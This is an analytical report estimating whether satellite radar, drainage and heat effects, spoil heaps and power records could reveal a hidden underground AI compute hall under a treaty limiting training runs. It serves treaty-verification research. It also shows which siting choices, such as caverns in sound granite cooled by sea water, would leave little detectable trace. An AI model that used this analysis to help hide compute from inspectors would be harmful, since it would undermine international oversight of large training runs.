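Companies already run data centres inside mountains. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine on Norway's west coast and, according to ABB, which supplied electrical equipment for it, lies 150 metres into the mountain. Data Center Dynamics' *Europe's biggest data center to open in Måløy, Norway* describes plans for 75 halls totalling 120,000 square metres, an average of about 1,600 each. Data Center Map's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* gives the roof height as 19 metres. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* reports that one level has 14 "streets" branching off a 300-metre avenue, with a capacity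 of 80 megawatts.

A second Norwegian centre, Green Mountain near Stavanger, uses a former NATO ammunition store. Cloudscene's *SVG-Rennesoy* lists six mountain halls, each containing a two-storey concrete building, with 22,600 square metres in total and room to expand to 52 megawatts. Both centres reuse older excavations, so neither can be used to test what radar would record while crews dug a new hall.

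The closest match in shape to a buried compute hall is a heat store that will hold hot water in the bedrock of Vantaa, Finland. Vantaa Energy's *Varanto* describes three caverns, each about 20 metres wide, 300 metres long and 40 metres high, with floors 100 metres below the ground. The company plans to finish the store in 2028.

The example here is smaller, with three parallel caverns in granite, each 150 metres long and 20 metres across. Their centres are 50 metres apart and 100 metres deep. The rock has a stiffness of 30 gigapascals and a Poisson's ratio of 0.25. The caverns are round in cross-section to keep the calculation simple. Digging them removes about 141,000 cubic metres of rock, not counting the access tunnels.

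A single floor through all three caverns would cover about 9,000 square metres. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 20,000 H100s draw 32 megawatts and need at least 5,000 square metres, including cooling equipment. At that density, the caverns would draw 58 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* gives about 2,000 square metres for a 10-megawatt facility, at which density the caverns would draw 45 megawatts. The calculations below use 50 megawatts, enough for about 31,000 H100s by Parshall's figures.

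A hall of this size would matter for a treaty that limits training runs. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about two years, and two of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban runs above that size. The hall would still be small compared with the largest open sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* puts the power of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio at 691 megawatts, nearly 14 times the hall's.

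### Digging in granite

At a depth of 100 metres, the weight of the granite above produces a pressure of about 2.7 megapascals. The closure formula predicts that the cavern wall will move inward by 1.1 millimetres (1.25 × 2.7 million × 10 / 30 billion metres). Together, the three caverns lose only about 32 of their 141,000 cubic metres.

A very long cavern with this closure would lower the surface by 0.34 millimetres. Each cavern is only 150 metres long, so the middle one would lower the surface directly above it by 60% of that, or 0.20 millimetres. The caverns on either side add 0.15 millimetres each, for a total of 0.5 millimetres.

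The rebound from removing the rock's weight is almost exactly as large as the sinking. The excavation removes about 380,000 tonnes, and the elastic formula for a buried load gives 0.5 millimetres of uplift at the same point. For short caverns, the result hardly depends on the choice of reference point, unlike the result for an endless tunnel. With these assumptions, the ground above the hall neither sinks nor rises noticeably, and a different cavern shape or sideways pressure would change the net movement by only a fraction of a millimetre.

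Measuring even half a millimetre of vertical movement would take decades of images. That movement is 0.4 millimetres along Sentinel-1's line of sight. In the earlier example, where the points shared some of the atmospheric error, averaging 25 good points gave an error of about 2.2 millimetres per date. To reduce the error to a third of the movement by averaging over dates, an analyst would need about 560 images from before the digging and 560 from after it. At one image every 12 days, that is 18 years on each side. Slow errors from soil moisture and vegetation would probably hide the movement anyway.

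A much larger hall would change this less than its size suggests. Matching the power of Prometheus at the same density would take about 42 caverns, which would fit in a block roughly 560 metres square. Closure of the caverns would lower the ground at the middle of the block by about 1.5 millimetres, and the rebound would raise it by about 3, leaving it slightly higher than before.

Rock quality makes a bigger difference. If joints and faults reduced the stiffness from 30 gigapascals to 3, the closure and the rebound of the three-cavern hall would each grow to about 5 millimetres. They would still largely cancel each other unless the rock around the caverns cracked and loosened. That would add settlement, but the elastic formulas can't predict how much.

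### One cavern in clay

The result is very different in soft ground. Just one of the caverns, centred 35 metres down in clay with a volume loss of 1% and a width factor of 0.5, would cause a settlement of 72 millimetres. Its cross-section is 314 square metres, so the trough has a volume of 3.1 cubic metres per metre of cavern. Dividing that by 2.51 × 17.5 metres gives the settlement.

The trough would be about 105 metres wide. TerraSAR-X could resolve it easily, but for Sentinel-1 it would be only about half as wide as the ten-pixel rule requires. A volume loss of 0.5% would halve the settlement and a loss of 2% would double it, and radar could detect any of these amounts over coherent ground.

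The movement along Sentinel-1's line of sight would be about 57 millimetres, almost exactly two full cycles of C-band phase. If it all occurred between two images, an isolated point at the centre would seem not to have moved. Such rapid movement is unlikely for a cavern this size, since crews took nine months to dig the smaller one in Los Angeles. Spread over nine months, the movement would average less than 3 millimetres between images.

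The ground settles much more above a cavern in clay than above one in granite, mainly because clay flows into the opening, while granite springs inward by a millimetre and stops. Depth accounts for little of the difference. For a very long cavern of the same size in the same clay at a depth of 100 metres, the trough formula gives about 25 millimetres of settlement, roughly 70 times the closure settlement of a single long cavern in the granite.

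### Water leaking into the caverns

Drainage could move the ground above the granite hall more than the digging would. The earlier drainage example was for a tunnel at the same depth in similar rock, so its results apply here if the caverns fully drain the rock above them. The ground would then settle by 0.6 to 1.4 millimetres in unbroken granite and about 10 millimetres in heavily fractured rock.

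If the mountain as a whole were nearly five times softer than its unbroken granite, as at the Gotthard road tunnel, the drainage settlement would be about 7 millimetres. It would be zero if the mountain were dry or the hall well sealed.

The reasonable range is therefore zero to about 10 millimetres, and there is little basis for choosing a value within it without measurements of the fractures and water pressure. The figure could be far higher if there is soft clay in a nearby valley, as in Oslo.

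Drainage also spreads the movement over a larger area and a longer time. A cone-shaped bowl 10 millimetres deep and 1 kilometre across has a volume of 2,600 cubic metres, about 80 times the closure of the caverns. If it formed over three years, the centre would sink a little over 3 millimetres a year. Radar can measure that on good ground, especially with several years of earlier images. But the bowl might be deepest over a fault that crosses an access tunnel, rather than over the hall.

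### Heat from the machines

Once the hall is running, almost all the electricity the servers use turns into heat. Rock conducts heat too poorly to absorb 50 megawatts from caverns of this size. If none of the heat were removed, it would be enough to warm a 13-metre-thick shell of rock around all three caverns by about 3 °C every day. The walls would warm far faster than that average, because heat travels only about 30 centimetres into granite in a day. Air or water therefore has to carry nearly all the heat out.

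The small part that enters the rock makes it expand. Suppose the hall keeps its walls 5 °C warmer than the original rock for five years. The heat stored is then about the same as if a 13-metre shell had warmed by 5 °C throughout. For a long warm cavern, elastic theory gives the uplift U of the surface directly above as:

U = 2(1 + ν) × β × ΔT × A / (πz)

Here β is the expansion coefficient of the rock, ΔT is the average warming, A is the cross-section of the heated rock, z is the depth and ν is Poisson's ratio. A 13-metre shell around a cavern 20 metres across has a cross-section of about 1,350 square metres. With a typical expansion coefficient for granite of 8 millionths per degree, the uplift is 0.43 millimetres (2 × 1.25 × 0.000008 × 5 × 1,350 / 314 metres).

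Together, the three caverns would raise the ground by about 0.6 millimetres in five years, after allowing for their limited length. The rock absorbs an average of about 42 kilowatts of heat, less than a thousandth of what the servers produce. If the walls were 20 °C warmer instead of 5, the uplift would be about 2.6 millimetres, or 0.5 millimetres a year. With walls 5 °C warmer, the uplift would be less than 0.4 millimetres over the two years that Parshall allows for a large training run.

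A heating experiment at Stripa, an old iron mine in Sweden, supports the basic physics. Researchers heated granite beneath a tunnel floor and measured how far marks in boreholes moved apart. *Rock displacements during the buffer mass test at Stripa* reports steady, uniform expansion, with a maximum vertical strain of about 50 millionths, close to the free expansion of 40 millionths in the 5 °C example. The tunnel floor rose by only about 0.16 millimetres because the heated zone was small.

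None of these cases includes a comparable measurement for a whole warm cavern, but a simulation provides a check at much higher temperatures. Park, Rutqvist and colleagues (*Coupled thermal-hydrological-mechanical behavior of rock mass*, 2016) modelled an upright cylindrical cavern for storing heat, 20 metres across and 50 metres high, under 50 metres of granite. When they held the uninsulated cavern at 350 °C for 30 simulated years, the ground rose by a few centimetres.

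The simple elastic approach gives a similar result. The temperatures that Park and colleagues report imply that the rock within 33 metres of the cavern would have warmed by about 150 °C on average. Treating this hot rock as a compact source at the cavern's centre gives roughly 5 centimetres of uplift. This compares two calculations, without measurements from a real cavern, but the methods differ a great deal in detail. The simulation also included groundwater and steam, which had little effect on how far the heat travelled.

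In the same simulation, the zone hotter than 100 °C extended 9 metres from the cavern wall after 1 year, 15 metres after 3 years and 33 metres after 30. At a point 40 metres from the wall, the temperature hardly changed for the first five years. A hall built to last only a few years would therefore heat little of the rock above it.

### Chicago's warming ground

Heat has been leaking into the ground under cities for much longer. Rotta Loria (2023), in *The silent impact of underground climate change on civil infrastructure*, studied the Chicago Loop, a dense business district where basements, car parks and subway tunnels warm the soil. Sensors have recorded temperatures there since 2019. Rotta Loria built a three-dimensional computer model of the district and simulated the ground from 1951 to 2051.

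In the model, individual soil layers warmed by about 1 to 5 °C on average, and some spots by more than 15 °C. Most of the ground rose or sank by less than 1 millimetre, but close to heat sources it rose by more than 12 millimetres in places and sank by more than 8 in others. Over the simulated century, 12 millimetres averages about 0.1 millimetres a year, although the movement would have been faster in the early decades.

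The ground sinks because the softer clays under Chicago shrink when heated, as their grains settle into a tighter arrangement, whereas sand, limestone and hard clay expand. A warm hall in soft clay could therefore lower the ground instead of raising it. For the clay cavern described earlier, the same five years and 5 °C of warming would raise or lower the surface by about 0.7 millimetres, about a hundredth of the settlement caused by digging the cavern.

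The ground movements in the Chicago study were calculated rather than measured, so they are not direct evidence of what InSAR could detect. The modelled temperatures closely matched sensor readings, but the model uses the district's present layout for the whole century, leaves out building foundations and treats the soil as elastic. Its heat flows are still useful for comparison. The strongest sources put nearly 10 watts into each square metre of ground. The 5 °C example for the hall puts an estimated 1.5 watts or so into each square metre of cavern wall, which is within the model's range for ordinary basements and tunnels.

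Varanto may provide a much better test because it will store water at up to 140 °C, which will make its walls far hotter than those of a compute hall. If the walls averaged 50 °C above the original rock temperature, the uplift formula would give roughly 1 to 2 centimetres in five years, enough for radar to detect over a built-up area. Dahash, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based design of world’s largest cavern thermal energy storage*, have modelled how heat moves through the surrounding rock and plan to calculate the stresses next.

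### Pumping water for cooling

If the cooling water comes from wells, pumping it could move the ground more than the leaked heat does. Removing 50 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 1.2 cubic metres of water a second, or more than 100,000 a day. That is at least 25 times what the deep wells beside Seattle's rescue shaft pumped. Few groundwater sources could supply that much for long, which is one reason large cooling systems of this kind tend to use rivers or the sea.

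Cooling towers need much less water because evaporation removes a great deal of heat. Removing 50 megawatts this way would take about 1,800 cubic metres of water a day, roughly half the flow of the Seattle wells. If this lowered the water level by 10 metres in a layer of sand and clay 50 metres thick, with a stiffness of 200 megapascals, the surface would sink by 25 millimetres. In fractured rock with a stiffness of 5 gigapascals, the same fall in water level would lower the surface by only 1 millimetre.

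*Bayesian Poroelastic Aquifer Characterization from InSAR Surface Deformation Data. Part I (2020)* shows that radar can detect the effect of pumping at a single well. It describes a 2003 aquifer test with ten precise GPS stations around the well. An interferogram from 4 May to 26 October, with noise of about 3.2 millimetres, showed a bowl of sinking ground south-east of the well and a patch of rising ground to the north-west. A second interferogram that ended nearly a year later showed a similar pattern, so the ground probably moved little after the test.

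The sinking was not centred on that well, and a hall's wells might be some distance from the hall itself. A subsidence bowl that appeared when a suspected hall started up would, on its own, be weak evidence that the hall was operating, because groundwater pumping caused about half of the human-made ground movement that Semple and colleagues listed in North America.

Many data centres would leave no such bowl because they need little or no groundwater. Lefdal gets its cooling from the nearby fjord, where the water is about 8 °C all year, and Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* lists the site's water usage rating as zero. Systems that release heat directly into the air also need almost no groundwater.

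### Which of these movements radar could detect

The smallest detectable movement depends on the surface above the hall. On bare rock, a rate measured over six years had an error of about 0.6 millimetres a year, including errors that persist between images. A detection threshold of three times that error is about 2 millimetres a year. A sudden drop would have to be about 5 millimetres to stand out from the average of the earlier images.

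Cities have more good measurement points but also more movement unrelated to excavation. Given the scatter in measurements at supposedly stable places in Busan, a reasonable threshold for a group of points in a city is about 3 millimetres a year, or a total drop of 10 millimetres, though ground surveys could lower it.

Forest is harder to assess. Staniewicz and colleagues tracked uplift of 3 millimetres a year under the trees at the Three Sisters volcanoes, but the uplift there is kilometres wide and had reached 30 centimetres in an earlier, faster phase. A trough over the hall would be a few hundred metres wide at most, unless drainage enlarged it. At best, an analyst could probably detect movement of 5 millimetres a year or a 20-millimetre drop in such a small forested area, and C-band data may contain no usable points there.

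With these rough thresholds, the estimates compare as follows:

| Effect | Estimated movement | Bare ground | City | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digging three caverns in sound granite | Under 1 mm | No | No | No |
| Draining sound granite | Up to 1.4 mm | No | No | No |
| Draining heavily fractured rock | About 10 mm over three years | Probably | Borderline | Unlikely |
| Warm walls in granite | 0.6 to 2.6 mm over five years | No | No | No |
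| Digging one cavern in clay | About 70 mm | Yes | Yes | Probably, in L-band |
| Pumping cooling water from loose sediment | About 25 mm over two years | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The result for clay under forest assumes that an L-band satellite imaged the site before and after the digging. NISAR can meet that condition only for digging that began after August 2025.

Drainage and heating can also offset each other. If draining fractured rock lowers the surface by 5 millimetres over five years while the warm hall raises it by 2.6, the net drop would be only 2.4 millimetres. But drainage usually starts during the digging and then slows down, while heating starts when the machines do and continues for as long as they run.

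The entries that depend on water are the most uncertain. The other granite entries would stay below the thresholds even if the granite were half as stiff or the walls warmed twice as much, but a single water-bearing fault could change the drainage result.

### Signs at the entrance

In sound granite, the excavated rock would be far easier to detect than any ground movement above the hall. If the rock expands by 30% when broken, the 141,000 cubic metres removed would form a heap of 184,000 cubic metres, enough to cover 3.7 hectares to a depth of 5 metres. Moving it in 15-cubic-metre loads would take about 12,000 truck journeys.

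A heap of that area would cover several hundred Sentinel-1 pixels, and radar change detection could help date its growth. The heap would also move more than the ground above the hall. At the settling rate assumed for loose rock at Pickaxe Mountain, its surface would drop 25 millimetres in a year, about 50 times the settlement from the caverns' closure.

Work at the entrance would continue after the digging ended. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, according to figures that Teague and colleagues cite. Not every interruption needs a technician, but reseating cables, cleaning optical connections and replacing failed parts are manual jobs. A large hall therefore needs staff, spare parts and a usable road for as long as it runs, as ordinary industrial sites do.

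### What the movement says about the hall's use

The ground responds to the volume of rock removed, the water drained and the heat stored, none of which is specific to computing. The three caverns would produce the same settlement whether they held servers, ammunition or nothing. Varanto, a heat store, will have a similar layout and much warmer walls, and its 1.1 million cubic metres of excavation will produce nearly eight times as much spoil as the example hall. From ground movement and spoil alone, an analyst could mistake it for a very large compute hall.

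Heating is the only effect in the granite case that comes directly from the machines, and the uplift it causes is too small to measure. The cooling system removes nearly all the heat the machines produce, so even a perfect measurement of the uplift would show only how much heat had stayed in the rock, not the total. Two halls with the same wall temperature would lift the ground by the same amount even if one drew ten times as much power.

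Electricity use is better evidence of what a site does. Parshall notes that AI training draws power at a steady rate day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. The 32 megawatts needed for 20,000 H100s is as much as 26,000 American homes use. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the size of the load alone cannot identify an AI site. Grid records also don't cover power that a site generates itself.

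Ordinary satellite photographs can also show the equipment outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists substations, rows of backup generators and cooling units among the features that help identify a data centre. Cooling units also give a rough idea of its power, though 404 Media reports Epoch AI's warning that a site's real cooling capacity could be half or twice what Epoch's model estimates.

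These images cannot show the chips inside a building or a mountain. The number of chips would not show what they were doing, and Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. Companies often rent computing power from one another, sometimes under secret agreements. An inspector would need access to the hardware, or to reliable records of its work, to establish whether a hall was doing a forbidden training run.
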